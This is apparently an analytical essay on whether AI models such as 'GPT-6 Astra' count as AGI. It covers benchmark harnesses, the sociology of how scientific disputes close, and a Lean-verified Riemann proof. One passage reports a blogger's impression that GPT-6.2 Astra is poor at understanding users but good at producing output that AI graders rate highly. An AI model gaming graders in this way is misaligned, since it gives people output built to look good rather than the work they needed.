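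Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the comparison separates direct tests of Astra from earlier systems' results, estimates, and abilities for which no comparable evidence was found. Its imitation-game results come only from earlier GPT models. It also does not credit Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, because a more capable internal model produced it. The society concluded that the evidence did not yet support calling Astra AGI. Much of the evidence was missing rather than negative, so this conclusion leaves open whether Astra would pass the tests it has not taken.

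| Definition | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Probably passes a five-minute game, since an earlier model did |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Level unclear without comparisons across many more tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Doubtful because of long-term memory |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Not shown, with no evidence for the robot task |

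OpenAI's own definition is one of the harder ones for Astra to meet. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business processes. OpenAI published no Astra result for GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. These figures make it hard to argue that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work.

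The consulting firm Forrester reached the opposite conclusion from the AGI Society. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) says that Astra meets a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Forrester deserves some credit for setting its criteria in advance. The criteria are learning, collaboration and building tools, and its analysts concede that Astra learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. Their "competent" AGI may need close supervision, so the word means much less than it does in DeepMind's scale.

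### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Much of the excitement about Astra came from one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions. The system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns, because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

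The score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more in the total. A system could get Astra's 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some levels perfectly and failing the rest, so the score doesn't measure the share of games solved.

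The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
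|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with a great deal, and its worst score was 34 points above the best standard score. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently mattered far more than thinking harder about each move. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

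The dispute over which score counts began before Astra. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran Sol, this time retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations, and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that software made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of it, was off limits, but that general features available to every customer were acceptable if the settings and cost were reported. This distinction is sensible because, with benchmark-specific software, the people who write it do part of the learning.

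OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. Many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerated the improvement because the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted that its own coverage had done this. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The 38.3% that OpenAI had reported for Sol would be a fairer comparison for the 99.9%, though OpenAI ran that earlier test itself.

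The 62.7% score is better for ranking models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. There is a good case for using the 99.9% score to compare Astra with people, since human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, where choosing what to write down is part of the challenge. That is reasonable to ask of AGI, but it makes the comparison with human players less direct.

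Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it learns this kind of game efficiently. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test measures one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

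### Assessments of newer models

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He defined AGI as AI that equals most human experts "at most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, he judged that the model "almost" met this definition. From a single prompt, it turned a small keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and designed a newsletter for equipment sellers, using public agendas from 201 local governments.

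These tasks are more varied than most benchmarks, and Fable couldn't have been trained for them specifically. But Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and a business can be well designed without earning money. He uses the term "jagged" for a system that is excellent at some tasks and far worse than people at others, sometimes within the same job, a pattern that an average score would hide.

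OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, seems even more uneven. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credits it with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing output an AI grader will rate highly. One would expect that last trait in a model that developers trained against automatic graders. This is one experienced user's impression, though he says most of the feedback he has seen was also negative.

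### The case that human-level AI is already here

Some researchers think these tests are too demanding. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task. He reasons that predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters it can attempt almost anything people can ask for. People who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics, but he thinks language models don't separate language from such abilities.

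This is a good argument that language models are general, but it doesn't establish how well they do all those things, and the models of 2023 did many of them badly. Agüera y Arcas accepts that how well they perform is a separate question, so his disagreement with his critics is partly about whether the definition of "AGI" should require a certain level of performance.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made the stronger claim that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. General intelligence, they wrote, doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or resemblance to a human mind, because no individual person meets such standards; Einstein, for example, couldn't speak Mandarin. They proposed judging machines the way people judge one another, by what they can do across many subjects. They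 pointed to models that hold ordinary conversations, pass the Turing test, win medals at mathematics olympiads and help with research.

Their point about consistency is hard to answer. Three of Marcus's ten tasks call for work that could win a major prize. The AGI Society notes that he and Brundage regarded success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality, so to pass, a system would need at least one prize-level achievement, which hardly any human could manage. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do himself. His complaint has a similar problem, because a system can match an ordinary person without surpassing an expert.

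The more serious objections concern learning. Bach's complaint that models need far too much text is partly about efficiency, and Chen and colleagues answer that an ability is no less real because it took a lot of data to learn. But this doesn't address learning after training. People go on learning at work for years, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A person with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent but would struggle to keep most jobs. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about intelligence even if Astra remained far from meeting the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is about work.

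People who define the threshold differently can still disagree about whether AI has crossed it, however capable AI becomes. Huxiu is therefore wrong to argue that the debate would be over if AI had really crossed it.

### The AI effect

Supporters of the "already here" view often complain of the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Musser says the field repeatedly redrew the boundary between people and machines, after chess, Go and the first chatbots.

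The complaint has some force, but people also change their minds about human intelligence. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum that knowing many facts was once a hallmark of intelligence, before encyclopedias and the internet made it less valuable. People also sometimes learn from a machine's success that a task was easier than they thought, or that a method with no wider use can solve it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Chatbots can now tell jokes, but this doesn't show that they can do the other tasks on his list.

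Correcting a test is different from moving the goal. Someone who corrects a test still wants to measure the same thing, and points to a fault that would matter whoever took it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst was still testing whether the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic when he used questioners who didn't know the answers, and Hans failed. ARC Prize's decision to publish both of Astra's scores is a correction in the machine's favour. The foundation still wants to know how efficiently a system learns, and it accepted that a harness which discards a model's reasoning could understate that efficiency.

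Moving the goal for AGI means changing its definition. Huxiu recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" around 2002 for a book about machines with general abilities, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Someone who does so can deny that Astra is AGI without finding fault with any of its results, because this definition requires more than the earlier one did.

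People can also make a milestone easier to reach by loosening its definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work. At Astra's launch, Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu. AGI in this looser sense is much easier to achieve than AGI as the charter defines it.

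The most useful evidence for telling a correction from a moved goal is what people said beforehand. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't move the goal when it refused to call Astra AGI. It does acknowledge that it was wrong to expect people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. A critic could still object that a foundation which builds a harder test after every success will never have to admit that AGI has arrived. Chollet's answer is that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That criterion stays the same while the tests change, but one failed search for such a task wouldn't show that none exists.

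## How a disputed milestone comes to be accepted

Even under Chollet's criterion for AGI, somebody would have to decide when people had searched long enough for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Sociologists of science have studied such decisions since the 1970s. Their work helps explain why mathematicians settled one 2026 claim within a day while arguments over AGI continue.

### Closure

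In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) used ideas from research on scientific controversies to explain how the bicycle got its present form. In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the Ordinary, which had a huge front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* names four groups with views about it: manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. Young riders liked its speed and the chance to show off their skill, while many others thought it was dangerous.

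*Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* explains that the members of each of Pinch and Bijker's "relevant social groups" share one interpretation of an object, and that the differences between groups show the object's "interpretive flexibility". AGI is also open to different interpretations, since OpenAI's charter defines it by the paid work a system can do and ARC Prize by how efficiently a system learns.

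Closure is the end of a dispute over what an artefact or result is. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, designers stop changing an object when the relevant groups accept that it works for them, rather than when it works objectively. Pinch and Bijker describe two ways this happens. In rhetorical closure, someone declares the problem solved and the others stop objecting. One manufacturer tried this by advertising its bicycle as almost absolutely safe. In the second, the problem is redefined. Air-filled tyres were meant to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't mind. They laughed at the tyres until riders using them began winning races. The tyres then came to be seen as a way to go faster.

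Huang's announcement that Astra had achieved AGI was an attempt at rhetorical closure, which means persuading people that a dispute is settled. It failed because researchers kept objecting. Redefining the problem may be more likely to succeed, since businesses could stop asking whether a system is AGI once they know which jobs it can do. However, the social construction of technology, the theory these ideas come from, has no rule for who decides which groups are relevant. People with little influence may still object after everyone else has stopped debating the question.

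### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, found a deeper difficulty when he studied the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. His signals were far stronger than theorists expected. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and Weber replied that their detectors weren't good enough.

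Collins pointed out that a good detector is one that finds gravitational waves if they are there, but the detectors were supposed to establish whether any waves were strong enough to find. He called this circle the experimenters' regress.

Physicists disputed Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, and they tried to settle the matter by calibration. They sent small electrical pulses of known strength into their detectors and checked whether the instruments registered them. Weber's way of analysing data was worse at picking up these pulses, but he could answer that real waves might have a different shape. Critics then found an error in one of his computer programs. They also found that he had reported simultaneous signals from his detector and another laboratory's, when the two recordings were actually four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones. By 1975 hardly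 any physicist believed him.

Collins argued that no single result had forced physicists to reject Weber's claim, and that they had to judge which objections mattered. His critics answer that physicists judged well, because other groups also applied Weber's method of analysis to their own data and still found nothing. Collins never called Weber's opponents irrational. He argued that reasonable people needed more than the experimental results to end the dispute, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

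The regress applies to a test for AGI as follows:

1. A company reports that its model has passed the test. This is evidence of AGI only if the test is a good one.
2. A good test is one that AGI passes and other systems fail.
3. To check whether the test does this, researchers need examples of systems that they already know to be AGI.
4. There are no agreed examples, because people disagree about whether this model or any earlier one is AGI.

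Someone who thinks a model is AGI will take a pass as a sign that the test works, while a sceptic will take it as a sign that the test is too easy. If the model fails, the sceptic will trust the test and the believer will doubt it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 caused this kind of argument, with one side blaming the harness for the lower score and the other thinking the higher score came too easily.

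Researchers can calibrate a test for AGI on people, since everyone agrees that people have general intelligence. This is useful, but it substitutes people for AGI, much as physicists substituted electrical pulses for gravitational waves when calibrating their detectors, and a test that works well on people may be unreliable for machines.

Collins's study of a type of powerful laser suggests a better way to settle such disputes. Physicists struggled to build working copies, but they never argued about whether a finished copy worked, because a working one could burn through concrete. A test for AGI would need a similarly unmistakable result that both sides had agreed on beforehand. A system that held an ordinary office job for a year, under a manager who wanted it to fail, might come close.

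Even then, people could disagree about what the result meant. Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer (2006) distinguish the regress over truth from regresses over usefulness and relevance. An employer might be satisfied that the system was useful while a psychologist denied that office work was relevant to general intelligence.

### Sputnik, Deep Blue and AlphaGo

People often compare AI announcements with three earlier milestones. In each case, observers agreed fairly quickly on what had happened but argued for much longer about what it meant.

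| | Sputnik, 1957 | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit | IBM's computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion | DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go player |
| Who judged | Anyone with a suitable radio | Match officials and chess experts | Match officials and Go professionals |
| What people disputed | Whether the Soviet Union led in science and missiles | Whether IBM's staff had helped the machine, and whether chess requires intelligence | Whether the program could beat the top-ranked player, and whether its methods would work elsewhere |
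| What ended the dispute | American successes in space | Ordinary computers that beat champions | A 3–0 win over the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017, and later programs built with similar methods |

Sputnik was very easy to verify because amateurs around the world picked up its radio signal. The argument was about whether America had fallen behind. President Eisenhower said the satellite itself didn't worry him at all, while his opponents in Congress called for urgent action. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and passed a law to fund science education.

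Research from the time doesn't support the many later accounts of a nation in panic over Sputnik. The pollster Samuel Lubell interviewed Americans about the satellite and found no sign of public hysteria. The social scientist Donald Michael, who reviewed the opinion surveys in 1960, concluded that the space age had made much less impression on the public than political leaders and the press had claimed. Politicians, journalists and military officers were alarmed, and their reaction was enough to change policy.

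Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had intervened in the second game and asked to see the computer's records. IBM refused a rematch and retired the machine, but later published the records. The accusation became unimportant because the result became easy to repeat. In 2006 a commercial program running on an ordinary computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion. Most people also settled the larger question of whether such a win showed general intelligence by no longer treating chess as a sign of it.

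AlphaGo won by four games to one, although Lee Sedol had expected to lose one game at most. South Korea's Go association gave the program an honorary ninth dan, its highest rank. Two days after the match, the president spoke of an "AlphaGo shock" and the government announced about a trillion won ($860 million) for AI research, though it was unclear how much of the money was new.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". DeepMind says that more than 200 million people watched the match against Lee Sedol, but that measures interest rather than shock. When the program played Ke Jie in China a year later, the authorities reportedly told Chinese media not to broadcast the games live. Two months later, the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The comparison may fit better than Kai-Fu Lee intended, because in both cases there is more evidence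 of alarm among officials than among the public.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have the strictest rules for accepting a claim, and the use of computers in proofs has tested those rules for fifty years. *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, covers much of this history. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and checked them using more than a thousand hours of computer time. Haken's son noticed that mathematicians over 40 distrusted the computer's part of the proof, while those under 40 distrusted the hundreds of pages done by hand.

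MacKenzie also described a dispute about the meaning of "proof" that led to a lawsuit. British government scientists had designed a computer chip called VIPER, and its promoters said there was a mathematical proof that the design was correct. A company that had bought a licence sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, arguing that no such proof existed. Some experts counted the mathematical work on the chip as a proof, but others wanted a complete chain of logical steps. The company went out of business before a judge could decide.

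A formal proof is a complete chain of logical steps that a computer can check mechanically. Such proofs used to take enormous effort to write. According to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the four-colour theorem had no formal proof until 2005, 29 years after Appel and Haken proved it. In 1993, supporters of a plan to formalise mathematics had to answer critics who thought very hard proofs would need an "utterly ridiculous amount of work".

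Most mathematicians who write formal proofs now use Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean relieves a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no researcher can personally check every result they rely on. AI has since made this problem much worse by producing proofs faster than anyone can read them, but it has also made formal proofs much easier to write.

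### The mathematical claims of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not finished examining it. On 6 October OpenAI had also released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to spend months or years working through them. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that the others could contain errors.

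The 722 manuscripts therefore differ in status. One claims that two n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied in a number of steps that grows little faster than n^2.25. The previous record was about n^2.37. Bauschard, who believes that the singularity is under way, says independent mathematicians have already written up this argument and extended it. No such independent work has been reported for most of the other manuscripts.

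The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be.

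People announce proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says experts took Alpöge's seriously because he is an established number theorist and because he released the proof as Lean code. Relying on his reputation is the sort of social judgement that Collins studied. The Lean code made that judgement much less important, because anyone with a large enough computer could check the code.

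The code has 17 million lines, roughly eight times as many as Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built over years. On 21 November, the day after the announcement, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that they had checked:

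1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. Alpöge's code runs without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept every step.

People have to read very little of this themselves. The statement in the first condition is only a few lines long, and number theorists had examined it long before. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned, in a report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, that a Lean proof may establish something other than what its author meant. The third condition deals with this risk.

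*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of the checks as they ran. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and one checker verified all of it in just over three minutes. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support a construction that the proof uses, which Sutherland recorded as different from a rejection. He ran the checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose model helped find the proof. That would be worrying if his were the only checks, but many other people ran them too.

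Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* discusses the same worry about one computer checking another's work. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have rewritten its core checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version. Two of the checkers also come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. This breaks the regress about as well as burning concrete did, because mathematicians had agreed on the rules of logic long before they saw this proof.

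Reports from late November that nobody had checked the proof were out of date. On 22 November, Häggström (2026) answered the title question of *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* with "Probably", and nobody has reported an error since. But no one yet understands the proof. Alpöge has said that he hasn't mastered all of the mathematics in it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thinks that the proof is extremely likely to be correct but that no human understands it.

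Some critics say this means it is not fully a proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians have always needed proofs they can grasp and share, and that a reader can check without trusting anyone else. They are right about what mathematicians want from a proof, but their argument gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Appel and Haken's theorem also won general acceptance even though nobody could check all of its cases by hand.

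The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Under those rules, nobody could receive the prize before the end of 2028. In *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute accepts that the proof has passed formal verification, but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

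So mathematicians have settled whether the theorem is correct, but not what credit and value to give the proof. How AI companies announce results is also in dispute. TechCentral reports that more than 3,300 researchers have signed the Leiden Declaration, which warns against announcing mathematics in press releases and blog posts instead of through peer review. Lean can do much of a referee's work in checking correctness, but it can't establish whether a result is new or who deserves credit for the ideas.

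### Why the proof does not establish superintelligence

A Lean checker would accept the same 17 million lines whether a machine, a person or chance had produced them. The check therefore establishes the theorem but not how intelligent its author is. Inferring superintelligence from it, as Musk did, requires further evidence about how much of the work Claude did and how far Claude's ability extends.

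Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that Alpöge guided the work throughout. By Alpöge's account, he steered Claude towards a promising approach and Claude then overtook him. Marcus concludes that AGI has not arrived, since AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. This standard is too high for AGI, because hardly any human could have done this work even with guidance. The objection is much stronger against the claim that superintelligence has arrived, since a superintelligence should not need help from someone less capable.

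Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, as a feat of brute force that didn't carry over to much else. The comparison is partly fair, but Deep Blue could only play chess, while models like Claude also write software and answer legal questions. Marcus is right that mathematics is unusual, because a model can use Lean to check at once whether a step is valid. A doctor or a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, or never find out.

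Alexandr Wang of Meta, by contrast, argues that a lack of raw intelligence can't be what holds AI back in most other fields, because proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the intellectual work in nearly all of them, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. His argument assumes that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. Calculators have been a counterexample for decades, since they easily multiply ten-digit numbers, which is hard for most people, but can't fold laundry, which most people can do easily.

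Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that people had named the hypothesis more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerous AI. With earlier results, a sceptic could suspect that AI companies had publicised whichever famous problems turned out to be easy for their models. That objection fails here because people chose the problem in advance. Yudkowsky also expects the methods to work on anything that can be tested reliably, including much of AI research. But he compares the result to uranium that is not yet pure enough for a bomb, which is a warning about what comes next rather than a claim that superintelligence is here.

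Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody yet knows whether this is the case. Wang and Yudkowsky's case would be considerably stronger if the same methods had produced similar results in a field where results can't be checked quickly and reliably.

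On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, called it credible, though Masullo says it isn't ready for publication. If the proof holds up, one determined person could have solved the problem without AI. Claude would still have been much faster, since Alpöge worked on the problem with it for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO.

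### Contracts, markets and governments

Some institutions can't wait for researchers to agree on what a term means, so they define it for their own purposes. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave AGI legal consequences, and OpenAI's board could declare when it had been achieved. The board had a conflict of interest, because declaring AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

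In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified one. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel's decision or 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would run until 2032 regardless of the decision. The companies didn't explain in their announcement what test the panel would use, so the experts would have faced the regress too. Their verdict would have ended the dispute between the two companies without binding anyone else.

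No panel is publicly known to have given a verdict. By the time Astra appeared in September 2026, Brockman could say that the term no longer affected the agreement. The companies had closed their dispute by removing the need for an answer, which is redefinition in Pinch and Bijker's sense.

Prediction markets have to decide whether a milestone has been reached so that they can pay the winners. The easiest way is to settle the bet on a company's announcement, but this measures what the company is willing to say. A market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI would also need a rule for personal opinions like the one Brockman gave at Astra's launch. Detailed criteria avoid this problem, but as the Metaculus questions show, they can become outdated before they are met.

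People can dispute even the meaning of a plain word. In 2025, users of the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers that several news organisations called a suit. The holders of a digital token, who vote on disputed results, decided that it wasn't one. Some of those voters may have had money on the outcome. Such a vote determines who gets paid, but it is poor evidence of whether he wore a suit, and a similar vote would be poor evidence of whether AGI had been achieved.

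Governments have begun to use the word "superintelligence" without waiting for a definition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and dealt with internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. A company can adopt all of these whether or not a superintelligence exists, so the accord's title is not an official finding that one does.

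Diplomats left the word flexible too. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, while China's statement called it an AI dialogue. Evidently, two groups can hold the same meetings without agreeing on what they are about. Lawmakers who need to know exactly whom a rule covers usually choose something countable instead. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold is a convention, but a company can check whether a model exceeds it.

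### Whether acceptance makes a claim true

A realist, who holds that facts don't depend on what people think of them, will object that none of these procedures can make a claim true. For example, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake that had been there from the start.

Collins can accept this and still defend his method. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* places him in a school that looks for social influences on all beliefs, including true ones. In 2016 physicists announced that they had detected gravitational waves with a much more sensitive instrument, and this time other physicists believed them. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) asks why this claim was received differently from all the earlier ones. He rejects the answer that "this time it is real", because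 he wants to explain why nobody in the mainstream doubts it. Weber had also believed his waves were real. People at the time had to judge from instruments, data and reputations, since they had no separate access to the truth.

This is a good reply to anyone who explains a claim's quick acceptance by its truth, but it doesn't show that the evidence was interchangeable. In August 2017 detectors in the United States and Italy recorded gravitational waves from two colliding stars. A satellite picked up a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, and telescopes found the source the same day. Physicists still had to decide that these observations belonged together, but the match is hard to explain if there were no waves, and Weber never had comparable evidence.

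A claim that AGI or superintelligence has arrived would need the same kind of support from independent sources. Much of the current evidence comes from the companies making the claims, and Rosman told TechCentral that outsiders will partly depend on what these companies choose to disclose. Mathematicians could use Lean to check one theorem for themselves because Alpöge released everything they needed. Outsiders who want to check whether Claude is speeding up Anthropic's research have only a redacted report.

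## Who believes it, and how belief spreads

Most people with an opinion about AGI can't inspect a company's internal records, so they rely partly on what other people seem to believe. Surveys can show what researchers, forecasters and the public think, but rewording a question about when AGI will arrive can shift the answers by decades.

### Whether AGI exists

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AGI already existed. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. In the same survey, 5.9% thought superintelligence existed, and 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement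 was already happening. The survey defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to build a better version of itself, in a process that can continue with little human involvement.

The 103 people who answered the news site's questionnaire weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points. Their answers are also slightly inconsistent, since the percentages imply that 23 people thought AGI existed but only 20 thought current methods were enough to reach it. At least three therefore said it existed without agreeing that today's methods could definitely produce it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. The respondents all answered about six weeks before Alpöge announced his proof.

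The figure that sceptics cite most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a leading scientific society in the field. Of its 475 respondents, two-thirds were mainly academics and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question asked only about that method, so someone who expected a new idea to bring AGI by 2030 could have answered with the majority. It is also unclear how many people answered it, because respondents chose their topics. Just over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and if the same share took those on AGI, the 76% amounts to about 200 people.

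Believers misread the figure too. Chen and his colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence, treat it as a sign that experts are reluctant to admit this. EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* reports that Chen's group attributes the reluctance to inconsistent definitions, fear of being replaced and commercial interests. Any of these may affect what experts say, but the AAAI question wasn't about whether AGI had arrived.

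### When people expect it

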